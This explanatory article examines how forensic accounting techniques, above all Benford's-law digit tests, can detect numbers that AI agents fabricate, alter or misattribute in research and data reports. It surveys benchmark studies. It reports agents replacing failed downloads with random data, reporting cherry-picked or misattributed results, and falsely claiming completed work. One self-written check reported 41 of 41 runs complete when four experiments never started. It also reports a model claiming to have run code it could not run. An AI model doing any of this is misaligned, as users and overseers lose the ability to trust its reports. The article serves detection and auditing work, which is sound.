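# Detecting numbers fabricated by AI agents with forensic accounting techniques

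## How false numbers get into an AI agent's report

Forensic accountants search financial records for fraud and error. To find numbers that somebody made up or changed, they compare how often each digit occurs with how often it should, redo the arithmetic, trace entries back to invoices, and ask banks to confirm balances. They developed these methods to deal with human bookkeepers and human fraud, but in the last few years AI agents have begun to produce such numbers too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through many steps, such as running code and writing files, and then reports a result. Agents now analyze data, keep books and write whole research papers, and some of the numbers they report are false.

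How well an auditor's methods work on an AI agent's report depends on how the false numbers arise. A check that finds made-up figures may fail to detect a real figure in the wrong place.

### From data to report

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-research agent that works in the usual loop. A user asks a question in plain language. The model decides what data it needs, uses a search tool to find it in a public archive, writes and runs Python code, reads the printed output, and chooses the next step. It repeats this process until it judges that it has an answer, then writes the report.

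The last step, writing the report, is the most vulnerable to false numbers. The language model writes the program's results into the report as text, just as it writes the words around them, and nothing in the cycle ensures that the reported numbers match the program's output. Some agents avoid this problem by having their code insert results directly into the paper's source file, but they aren't required to do so.

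An agent's artifacts are the files it leaves behind, such as data, code, logs and result files, and a later checker has little else to work with. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) published a large set of artifacts from a benchmark. In it, an agent receives a scientific paper, its code and data, and a direction for further research, and must submit a follow-up paper with the code and execution logs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed the release. For each submission, the researchers had the agent's whole working directory, including the paper's source, code, configuration files, logs and every result file. For some agents, they also had a transcript of the steps.

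Even so, the records are often incomplete. Lee and colleagues found the required files or records inadequate in 128 of 135 submissions. Agents left out, for example, training logs for each repetition of an experiment or a plan timestamped before the evaluation. An agent may also calculate a value without saving it.

### Four kinds of false number

An invented number is a reported value that no measurement, record or computation produced. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-advice system whose answer about an inland city put the nearest coastline "approximately 392 kilometres" away, although the data it had received contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right, but it still counts as invented because the model supplied it from its training. A reader could not tell it from the neighboring figures that were based on data.

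An altered number is a value that a computation produced but that changed before it reached the report. One paper from the benchmark reports 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs show 320. It is unclear from the files whether the agent changed the 320 or wrote down a planned 400 and never corrected it. Code can also alter numbers, as when one line subtracts a constant from a whole data set to shift the values onto an expected baseline. Pantiukhin and colleagues had their system check for such lines before running them.

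A misattributed number is a real value from the agent's files that the report gives for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found this kind more common than numbers with no source. One paper they quote reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for the agent's new method, but in the files that is the baseline's score. Another paper reports that a method increases the number of quantum gates by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files is a time in seconds.

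True numbers can also mislead. Suppose an agent trains the same model twenty times, gets accuracies between 71% and 79%, and reports 79% without mentioning the other runs. The value is real, unaltered and correctly labeled, but readers will overestimate how well the method works. Agents in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, did much the same.

Besides these four, ordinary calculation mistakes can also put false numbers in a report. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a test in which an agent computed the water balance of large river basins but did not weight the cells by their share of land. Its results were within a few percent of the correct values. The agent accurately reported what its code returned, and only someone who did the calculation correctly could have noticed the error.

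Accountants separate fraud from error by asking whether somebody meant to deceive, and a reader can't tell that from the number alone. The 0.9992 would look the same whether the agent read the wrong row of a table or went looking for a flattering figure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label numbers without any source "not found" rather than fabricated, because an agent may have calculated such a value without saving it or copied it from earlier literature. Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the transcript of the agent's steps or measurements inside the model.

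### Two routes of invention

An agent can invent a number in two ways. The model can type it straight into the report, or it can write code that draws values from a random-number generator and report what the code returns. Both occur in a log of 28 incidents that Kuznetsov and colleagues compiled from four Earth-science agent systems their group developed and ran between 2023 and 2026.

The system itself typed the coastline distance. It seems to have done the same with any figures in an answer from another session, where the retrieval of climate data failed and the table of variables came back empty. The system still wrote a fluent answer, with no climate-model data behind it, and did not warn the user. The developers found out by reading the session log.

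False numbers can also enter a report through code. After downloads failed, agents put random numbers in variables named after real climate-model output. In one run, every attempt to reach a cloud archive failed, the last at a billing page that only a human could get past, and the agent made up the fields it could not download. The code then runs without errors and correctly calculates averages and trends from the false values, so the results look normal. Early versions of one system also published synthetic climate averages and made-up lookup tables, citing real but unrelated data sets.

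In several of these cases a technical failure came first. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) saw the same sequence in machine-learning research. Their coding agent ran into runtime errors or missing software and generated synthetic results instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to fabricate. They guess that the agent had learned to favor output that looks complete.

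What a checker can look for depends on how the false number got into the report. Random data can be traced to the code that generated them. Pantiukhin and colleagues' system scans every block of code before running it and raises a critical flag if a variable with a name like "mpi_sst" (sea-surface temperature from one particular climate model) takes its values from a random-number generator. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that this rule has been triggered in practice. As described, however, the rule depends on the variable's name, so the same random values under a neutral name would probably get through. Banning random numbers altogether would be no better, because many legitimate statistical methods need them.

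When an agent types a number into a report instead of computing it, no code produces the number. A checker has to notice that this code is missing or look for patterns in the digits, which may show that the model made the number up.

Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from their log. They included only incidents that somebody had happened to record or that they could trace to a session or a code change, so the log shows that such incidents happen but not how often.

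### How common the problem is

*Into the Unknown* gives the best recent figures. Lee and colleagues worked with ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, who contributed fifteen open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents, all at the frontier as of August 2026, attempted each problem once, for a total of 135 submissions. Each submission was checked against an integrity gate, a list of criteria such as whether the numbers in its paper trace to the logs. Only 21 submissions met every criterion.

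| Agent | Past the integrity gate (of 15) | With numbers that contradict the evidence (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 3 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 |

Pass rates differ widely between agents, even under a looser standard. When Lee and colleagues let submissions pass if they met 90% of the criteria, the top three agents' pass rates rose to between 60% and 87%, while the other six agents stayed at zero.

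A submission failed if it missed even one of its criteria, which numbered about 18 on average, so the 114 failures are not all cases of made-up results. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), followed by numbers that contradict the evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Many submissions had more than one of these problems. Only 2 submissions contained results that the agent had written directly into the code and presented as computed.

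The verdicts also came from a large language model (LLM) rather than human readers. The judge was GPT-6-Astra, the same model that powers the best-scoring agent. It graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if at least three runs agreed. Lee and colleagues did ask the scientists about the scientific goals, weaknesses and quality of some of the papers, but not about whether the numbers were genuine.

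To test how much the choice of judge matters, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last. This ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 21 out of 135, which might well have been twice as high with another judge.

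*MLR-Bench* reported in 2025 that about 80% of cases had fabricated or invalid results, a figure that still circulates. It comes from a single agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which an LLM judge found that 8 of 10 tasks rested on synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Compared with this figure, the 2 hand-written results in 135 submissions suggest that the crudest kind of fabrication may have become rarer, but the two benchmarks differ in tasks, judges and categories, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

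### Evidence the author does not control

Auditors treat a company's number as a claim that needs evidence, however plausible it looks. They prefer evidence that the company could not have shaped. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company.

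By that standard, nearly everything in an agent's working directory is inside evidence, including the agent's own checks. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but wrote a launch script that covered them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that all the experiments had finished, and had it check against the launch script's list. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned experiments had never started.

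One remedy is to prevent the agent from altering the measurement. *ForgeStencil* (2026), a system whose agents rewrite scientific programs to run faster, keeps the timer, the driver program and the reference for correct answers where the agents have no permission to write. This stops them from faking a timing, though they can still present a real one misleadingly, for example through an unfair comparison. Most agents work without such restrictions, so somebody has to check their numbers afterwards.

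### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

A check's catch rate is the share of false numbers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct numbers that it flags. How likely a flagged number is to be false depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all checked numbers that are false.

Take 1,000 numbers of which 10 are false, and a check with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 9 of the 10 false numbers, which sounds excellent. It also flags 99 of the 990 correct ones. Of the 108 flags only 9 are right, or one in twelve. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are right is

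bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If 300 of the 1,000 numbers were false, the same check would flag 270 false numbers and 70 correct ones, so nearly four in five flags would be right. If 1% of the numbers were false, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.9% for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

Even if only a small share of numbers are false, a large share of papers can contain at least one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extracted 14,577 numbers from 99 of the benchmark's papers, about 147 per paper. If each number had an independent 1% chance of being false, 77% of papers that length would contain at least one false number. The check in the example would still raise about 15 flags in a paper of that length with no false numbers.

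## Digit tests and the data they work on

A digit test is a statistical test of whether the digits in a set of numbers occur as often as they would in genuine data. It needs only the numbers, not code, logs or invoices, so it would be convenient for checking AI agents, whose records are often incomplete. But the test has to assume how the digits of genuine numbers are distributed, and the usual assumption is false for much of what agents report.

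### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Benford's law gives the probability that the first digit is d as

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, the digits 1 to 9 appear as the first digit in 30.1%, 17.6%, 12.5%, 9.7%, 7.9%, 6.7%, 5.8%, 5.1% and 4.6% of numbers, respectively. Leading zeros don't count, so the first digit of 0.042 is 4. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881 because the early pages of logarithm books were dirtier than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938 and checked it on river areas, atomic weights and baseball statistics.

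Steady growth can produce the pattern. A balance that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from $100 to $200, but only about thirteen months to get from $900 to $1,000. As it keeps growing, its first digit is 1 about 30% of the time.

Any positive number can be written as m × 10^k, where k is a whole number and m is at least 1 and less than 10. Its base-10 logarithm is k + log10 m. Changing k only moves the decimal point, so the first digit depends only on the fractional part, log10 m. The first digit is d when log10 m is between log10 d and log10(d + 1). If the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that the first digit is d is the width of this interval, log10(d + 1) − log10 d, which equals log10(1 + 1/d).

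Values that span several orders of magnitude usually come close to Benford's law. Their logarithms cover several whole units, and unevenness in one unit tends to cancel out unevenness in another. Lesperance, Reed and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Conformance with Benford's Law*, simulated data whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The best tests could distinguish 10,000 of these values from Benford data when the middle 95% spanned a factor of about 50, but no test could when it spanned a factor of more than 100,000.

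Mixing data from different sources can also bring it closer to Benford's law. *The Difficulty of Faking Data*, by the mathematician Theodore Hill, describes his theorem that random samples from many randomly chosen distributions approach Benford's law when they are combined. A company's ledger is such a mixture because it records postage, wages and machinery together. Converting the ledger to another currency doesn't change how well it fits the law, because multiplying every amount by the exchange rate shifts every logarithm equally.

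Data confined to a narrow range don't follow Benford's law. For example, nearly all adult heights in centimeters begin with 1, even without fraud. Assigned numbers, such as invoice numbers or sample labels, may not fit the law either, because they follow whatever scheme someone chose. Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, add house prices and normally distributed data to the unsuitable cases and recommend having at least 200 values. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, recommend 250, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000 and with little rounding. They conclude that psychology data rarely meet these requirements.

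### Second digits and last digits

Benford's law also covers later digits. The probability that the second digit is d is the sum of log10(1 + 1/(10k + d)) over k from 1 to 9, and this probability falls from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9. Second digits sometimes follow the law when first digits cannot. Eckhartt and Ruxton give the example of the FTSE 100 share index, whose values over the years have started with only some of the nine possible digits.

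By the fourth digit, the probabilities all lie between 9.98% and 10.02%. This is the basis of the last-digit test, which checks whether the ten possible final digits are equally common. The data don't need to span several orders of magnitude, but the values must vary by much more than ten units of the last decimal place, and nothing in how they are measured or printed can favor some endings.

That second requirement is easy to violate. Shops often set prices that end in 99 cents, people who read a dial often round to 0 or 5, and some software prints 0.850 as 0.85, which removes final zeros from the count. Small denominators also make some final digits more common than others. If a model answers 40 test questions, its accuracy must be a multiple of 2.5%, so at one decimal place every genuine result ends in 0 or 5. With 10,000 questions and accuracies spread over several percentage points,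 the digits in that decimal place should be close to uniformly distributed.

### Measuring the misfit

The most common statistic is Pearson's chi-square. With n numbers, of which O_d begin with digit d, it is

χ² = Σ (O_d − nP(d))² / (nP(d)),

summed over the nine digits. In genuine Benford data it averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time, so 15.5 is the usual threshold. Auditors also use the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap between the observed and expected shares:

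MAD = (1/9) Σ |O_d/n − P(d)|.

The MAD has no threshold derived from theory. Auditors mostly use cut-offs set by the accounting scholar Mark Nigrini, who counts a first-digit MAD below 0.006 as close conformity and one above 0.015 as nonconformity.

In a ledger of 500 amounts, each first digit from 1 to 9 might appear about equally often if somebody made up the amounts without knowing about Benford's law.

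| First digit | Observed | Expected | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 150.5 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 62 | 88.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 58 | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 56 | 48.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 55 | 39.6 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 53 | 33.5 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 51 | 29.0 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 49 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 46 | 22.9 | 23.4 |

The chi-square is 131, far above 15.5, and the MAD is 0.049, more than three times Nigrini's limit. Chance is not a plausible explanation. The entries might still be genuine if, for instance, the company mostly sells a few products at fixed prices, but an auditor would want to examine them.

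With only 40 amounts in similar proportions, and first-digit counts of 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the chi-square drops to 10.2. A quarter of genuine Benford samples score at least that high, so the test does not flag the amounts. The MAD hardly changes, at 0.045, and still indicates nonconformity, but this is weak evidence because 40 genuine Benford numbers have an average MAD of about 0.037. For samples of fewer than roughly 245 numbers, the average MAD of genuine Benford data exceeds Nigrini's limit.

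A narrower test does better here. Eckhartt and Ruxton recommend comparing the average first digit with its Benford value of 3.44. The average for the 40 amounts is 4.68, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than one in 500 samples. The test does better because it looks for only one kind of departure from Benford's law, a shifted average, so it would miss fabricated numbers whose high and low first digits balance out.

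### Sample size and the Equivalent Contamination Proportion

Suppose a share f of the values in a Benford data set is replaced by values whose first digits are all equally likely. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, derives the average chi-square that results:

8 + 3.6f + 0.40(n − 1)f².

The last term grows in proportion to n, so for any given f above zero, a large enough data set will fail the test and a small enough one will usually pass. Cano-Rodríguez calculates the number of values at which the average chi-square reaches the 5% threshold. At that size, the test catches roughly half of such data sets.

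| Share of values replaced | Values needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 185,982 |
| 5% | 7,296 |
| 10% | 1,780 |
| 25% | 264 |
| 50% | 58 |

In very large datasets, the chi-square test flags departures too small to matter. In a ledger of a million entries, about 600 payments of the same $9.99 monthly fee would raise the average chi-square to the rejection threshold.

Cano-Rodríguez's remedy is the Equivalent Contamination Proportion (ECP), the value of f that would produce, on average, the chi-square the auditor observed. It is found by solving the formula for f, and the same can be done with the MAD and other statistics. Because the ECP is a share between 0 and 1, it can be compared across data sets of different sizes. In his simulations it was close to the true share for sample sizes from 100 to 100,000.

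The ECP is 77% for the 500 amounts but only 27% for the 40 amounts, although the proportions are nearly the same. The simulations applied the formula to averages over 100,000 samples, and a single small sample can be far from the average. Forty amounts drawn at random from the ledger of 500 would have an average chi-square of about 21, because random scatter adds to the misfit. The counts in the example have unusually little scatter, so the formula underestimates the contamination. It can also overestimate it, since a quarter of entirely genuine Benford samples of 40 would get an ECP of 27% or more. The ECP is useful for showing that a significant result in a huge data set is trivial. In a small data set, the digits contain too little information for a reliable estimate, and the ECP comes without a margin of error.

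The ECP also does not estimate how many values are false. Cano-Rodríguez applied it to a study of COVID-19 deaths reported by US counties and got 100% for the full data set. He considers it more plausible that the counts never followed Benford's law, since many counties are small and their numbers cover a narrow range.

The same happens with the numbers that machine-learning agents report most often. Suppose an agent honestly measures thirty accuracies, spread evenly between 70% and 95%. Twelve begin with 7, twelve with 8 and six with 9. The chi-square is 173, higher than for the suspicious ledger of 500 amounts. If Benford's law applied, the chance of all thirty numbers beginning with 7, 8 or 9 would be less than one in 10^24. Because the law doesn't apply to these accuracies, the result is not evidence of whether the agent made the measurements.

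### What human fabricators get wrong

The usual argument for digit tests is that people who invent numbers spread the first digits too evenly. Diekmann (2004), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, tested this on students in statistics courses at the University of Berne. He asked them to invent plausible four-digit regression coefficients (how much an outcome changes when one factor increases by one unit) to support the hypothesis that higher unemployment benefits prolong unemployment.

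In the largest of three experiments, 14 students produced 882 coefficients, and Diekmann tested each student's numbers separately. First digits deviated significantly from Benford's law for only 3 of the 14 students, but second digits deviated for 10, third digits for 12 and fourth digits for 13. The students had favored small first digits without being told to, but most did not reproduce the expected distribution in later digits.

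Genuine coefficients did not always pass the first-digit test either. Diekmann collected two samples from the *American Journal of Sociology*. The first digits of about a thousand coefficients fitted Benford's law well, with a chi-square of 7.1, but those of another 1,457 failed with 21.1, mostly because too many began with 5. The test therefore passed most of the fabricators and rejected a sample of real results. Later digits look much more promising, since they caught 13 of 14 fabricators, but their false-alarm rate is unknown because Diekmann did not test individual honest researchers in the same way. Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, call it very doubtful that the Benford distribution can separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones.

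Raw data contain more numbers to test. Eckhartt and Ruxton compared animal behavior measurements from two studies that a publisher had retracted over suspicions of fabrication with three data sets that nobody had questioned. The first digits of the retracted data had chi-squares of 251 and 297. The other three had 8.4, 9.1 and 18.9, so one of them failed too. The retracted sets were also several times larger, which inflates their chi-squares. Cano-Rodríguez's formula corrects for size and gives ECPs of about 75% and 70% for the retracted data, compared with 4%, 12% and 38% for the rest. The gap is still wide, but five data sets are too few to estimate an error rate.

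In both retracted sets, the average first digit was lower than Benford's law predicts. Fabricators supposedly produce too many high digits, and an auditor who checked only for that surplus would have passed both sets.

The most detailed study of published papers concerns James Hunton, an accounting professor at Bentley University. The university concluded that he had falsified data in two papers, and journals retracted 37 of his papers because nobody could confirm that the data behind them were genuine. *Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law* (Horton, Krishna Kumar and Wood) compared the first digits in the retracted papers with those in 246 others, matched by journal, year and method. The average modified MAD, a version suited to small samples, was 0.0221 for Hunton's retracted papers and 0.0148 for the controls.

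The two groups differ clearly, but an editor has to judge one paper at a time. With a cut-off of 0.02, the test flags 51% of the retracted papers and 19% of the controls. At those rates, if one paper in a hundred were fabricated, about one in 38 flagged papers would be fabricated.

Horton and colleagues also predicted each paper's score from features such as its method and the number of digits it contained, and found that 27 of the 37 retracted papers (73%) scored above their prediction. Roughly half of the control papers must also score above their predictions, because they fitted the model to control papers and a regression line runs through the middle of its data, so the 73% is weaker evidence than it seems.

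Better evidence comes from two papers by other researchers who had used some of Hunton's data and retracted only the sections that relied on it. Without those sections, the papers' scores fell by about 33% and 25%, both to below 0.02. The method worked less well on other cases. For 45 retracted papers by four researchers in other fields, the average score was only 12% above that of the controls, and the digits in their regression tables showed no significant difference.

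### The dispute over financial statements

Accountants have argued for a decade about whether a company's annual statements can be tested in this way. In *Financial statement errors*, Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015) proposed the Financial Statement Divergence (FSD) score, which measures how far the first digits in one company's statements for one year depart from Benford's law. Their best argument is that when a company corrected misstated accounts, the corrected version tended to fit Benford's law better than the original for the same year. They also report that the score predicts misstatements the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later pursues. Columbia Business School promoted the score to auditors, investors and regulators as a quick and inexpensive screen that works for almost every company with accounts.

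One objection to the score is that simpler methods work better. *Compared to What?*, a critique in *Econ Journal Watch*, found that the F-Score, an established measure of misstatement risk, and a naive screen on sales growth both predicted the SEC's cases better than the score did.

*Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy* (Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez, 2025) shows that an error of any size can raise a financial statement's Benford divergence score, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, a company that inflates its revenue from $1.1 million to $1.9 million keeps the same first digit. A company that raises $980,000 to $1.02 million changes the first digit from 9 to 1. If its statements had too few 1s, the false version fits Benford's law better than the true one. In the paper's data, groups of companies with lower expected accounting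 quality did not have higher scores.

The two sides also disagree about whether honest statements follow Benford's law. Amiram and colleagues found no significant deviation from it in 86% of their cases and concluded that most statements conform. But the statements had only 125 line items on average, and Cano-Rodríguez calculates that under their criterion a set with more than a third of its values replaced could still pass. He puts the average ECP of these statements at 35%. It seems far more likely that honest accounts don't follow the law closely enough for the test than that a great many companies publish badly distorted accounts.

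The critics have the stronger case on single financial statements. An auditor with one set of 125 numbers, a few of them possibly wrong, learns almost nothing from the score, although corrected accounts may well fit the expected digit distribution better on average across many companies.

The sample-size objection is weaker for the underlying transactions. *Detecting Fraud in Development Aid*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, applied digit tests to a World Bank project in Kenya. It found patterns consistent with more fraud in sectors that are hard to monitor, and a World Bank forensic audit supported the results. Hill describes an earlier case from Brooklyn, where an investigator ran Nigrini's program on 784 checks from seven companies. The amounts on 103 of the checks did not fit the expected patterns, and the district attorney later charged bookkeepers and payroll clerks with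 theft. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, but in both cases investigators could check their suspicions against other records.

### Which agent outputs are suitable

A digit test can find only invented numbers, and only when there are many of them. It misses misattributed numbers because they are real values with real digits. It also misses an altered number, such as 400 epochs in place of 320, because the alteration changes only two digits in a whole paper.

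| Agent output | First and second digits | Last digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger or transaction list with thousands of amounts | Suitable | Only if prices don't favor certain endings |
| Large raw data set over several orders of magnitude, such as river flows | Suitable | Suitable if recorded finely enough |
| Large raw data set in a narrow range, such as air temperatures | Unsuitable | Suitable if recorded finely enough |
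| Invoice numbers, dates, sample labels | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Results table of thirty percentages | Unsuitable | Too few values |

The test works best on ledgers, but even there it can miss small amounts of fabrication. In a ledger of 5,000 entries, an agent would have to invent about 300 with evenly spread first digits before the average chi-square reached the threshold. The test is more useful for finding a batch of made-up entries than a single false invoice, so it makes sense to run it separately on each account or period that has at least a few hundred entries. Eckhartt and Ruxton's advice to test comparable data alongside the suspect data also applies to ledgers. If a company's books followed Benford's law for years and stopped in the month an agent took them over, that change is stronger evidence of fabrication than the chi-square alone.

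Digit tests suit large raw data sets if genuine data of the same kind follow Benford's law. An agent that fills a failed download with random numbers, all equally likely between 0 and some maximum, will often produce first digits that don't fit the law. Lesperance and colleagues found that every test they tried detected such uniform data easily, even with only 100 values. But random numbers from a distribution with a wide logarithmic spread would pass, and so would data fabricated to fit the law.

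Digit tests are much less promising for research papers. The benchmark papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined contain about 147 numbers each, and not all of these are suitable for the tests. Even if they all were, about a third would have to be invented before the average chi-square reached the threshold.

Digit tests are poorly suited to a results table of thirty percentages. The first digits don't follow Benford's law even when every value is genuine. The last digits may be uniform if the test sets were large, but with thirty values each digit is expected only three times, so chance variation hides almost any sign of fabrication. Even a fabricator who never ended a number in 0 or 5 would pass the chi-square test about six times in ten.

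## The patterns in numbers that language models invent

Digit tests work when the digits of invented numbers occur with different frequencies from those of genuine numbers. Diekmann's students made up coefficients whose first digits had roughly the right frequencies but whose later digits did not. Language models learned to write numbers from human text, and there is evidence that they picked up the habits of people who make numbers up. There is also evidence that they learned the digit patterns of the genuine data in that text, which would make their inventions harder to catch.

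### A preference for small digits

A language model learns from a corpus, a huge collection of text that includes prices, populations and measurements. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted the digits in one 22.4-terabyte corpus. Small digits were much more common than large ones, in roughly the proportions of Benford's law.

To test whether models pick up this skew, they assembled over 1,000 problems for each of seven kinds of arithmetic, such as additions, roots and number sequences. They balanced the problems so that the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. A model with no preference for particular digits would therefore write each one about 10% of the time, even if it made many mistakes.

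All six open models tested wrote too many small digits. In detailed results for four of the models on four of the tasks, the digit 1 made up 11% to 22% of the output.

The skew is stronger in wrong answers. For each one, Shao and colleagues recorded the first digit that differed from the correct answer. If the correct answer is 5,856 and the model writes 5,156, the first wrong digit is 1. In Mistral-7B, one of the models, these digits closely followed Benford's law. The digits of an invented number probably resemble these wrong digits more than the right ones, because the model has no correct value to reproduce.

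The preference for the digit 1 comes partly from a few of the model's neurons, the small units that make up its network. Switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored 1 lowered its share in all sixteen combinations of model and task. This corrected up to 5% of the answers but made others wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show that the corpus caused the preference, and Shao and colleagues don't claim that it does.

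An auditor who runs a first-digit test on a ledger mostly looks for digits that are too evenly spread. A model that produces 1s and 2s more often than higher digits might pass the test. This is an inference, because the experiment tested small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on arithmetic rather than on inventing data, and it counted digits in every position, not just the first.

A model's overuse of 1s could also be detected in the last digits of its numbers. In genuine Benford data, the skew toward low digits has almost vanished by the fourth digit, so a surplus of 1s among the last digits would be suspicious. If 12% of last digits were 1s and the other nine digits shared the rest equally, the average chi-square would reach the 5% significance threshold at about 1,800 values. If 22% were 1s, about 50 values would be enough.

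Invented data sets can also have a realistic overall shape. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-4o for fictional cities, web pages and companies, 1,000 at a time. Real data of these kinds often follow a power law, with many small values and a few very large ones. When the researchers asked only for realistic data, the power-law exponents were about 1.65, which is plausible. When they explicitly asked for a power law, the exponents rose to between 3 and 5, and the data had too few very large values.

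A realistic tail does not guarantee realistic first digits, however. Suppose the density of the values falls as x^(−a) and the smallest value is a power of ten. Then the share of values that begin with 1 is

(1 − 2^(1−a)) / (1 − 10^(1−a)).

The share of numbers starting with 1 is 47% for a = 1.65 and 76% for a = 3, both far above Benford's 30%. A first-digit test would reject both data sets. It would also reject genuine city data with the same exponent and minimum, so an auditor needs comparable genuine data here too.

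### Favorite numbers

Models show their habits most clearly when asked for a random number. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. The models were DeepSeek-R1 (a 14-billion-parameter version), Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. He used seven languages and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, and made 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in total. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each word or digit.

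The models favored 3 and 4 in the smallest range and 7 in the middle one. Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 chose 7 about 80% of the time, and Gemini chose it every time in English, even at the highest temperature. Between 1 and 100, the most common answers were 37, 47, 73 and 42, the joke answer to the meaning of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Most models never chose a number below 20 or above 90.

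People have similar favorites. In an online survey of 200,000 people that Coronado-Blázquez cites, numbers containing a 7 were popular and multiples of ten were the least popular. Models almost never picked 1, although it is the most common first digit in their training text. The preference for small digits therefore depends on the task. When asked for a random number, models seem to pick what people consider random, but when they make arithmetic mistakes, they favor the digits that are common in text.

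In the reasoning it writes before answering, DeepSeek-R1 suggested using a Python function to draw the number in more than 60% of cases. It couldn't run code, but it often wrote that it had run the function and obtained a result. Those numbers were invented and came with a false account of their source, much like the synthetic results that coding agents have presented as experiments.

Newer studies find the same habits. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability a model assigns to each possible answer, instead of asking repeatedly and counting the answers. The study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions. In all 15 pairs, the tuned version's answers were less random. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of about 3%, and the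 tuned version gave it 99.96%.

Tuning also makes models choose round numbers less often. Base models chose multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict. Tuned models almost never chose them between 1 and 100, and chose the other multiples of five only 16% as often as chance would predict. If this carried over to invented results, too few of them would end in 0 or 5. But an auditor can't simply search for the most common choices, because they differ between models. In ranges above 10, no number was the top choice in more than 42% of the tuned setups.

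Ansari tested fairly small models, but larger ones have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, with about a thousand separate requests for each distribution. The models failed to produce uniform or bell-curve samples, and the probability of such a poor fit by chance was below 10^−41 in every test. Changing the temperature did not fix this. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, a Qwen3 model with reasoning switched off always answered 42.

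These experiments start a new conversation for every number, but an agent inventing a results table writes all its numbers in one document and can take the earlier ones into account. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its previous answers, its choices from 0 to 9 became reasonably uniform, although it still tended to jump away from the last value. It also still had trouble producing numbers that followed the bell curve.

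Models also favor particular numbers less when they have more options. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models asked for an integer from −10 to 10 preferred ±3 and ±7, but that most models' four-digit PINs were close to uniform. An invented invoice amount such as $4,182.37 is more like a PIN than a small integer. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect a fabricated ledger to be full of 7s and 42s, and the studies of single random numbers probably overstate how easy such a ledger is to spot.

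### How TAB-AUDIT scores a paper

*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the published tables. It combines features such as how well the numbers suit their headings, how the columns rise or fall, and the number of decimal places.

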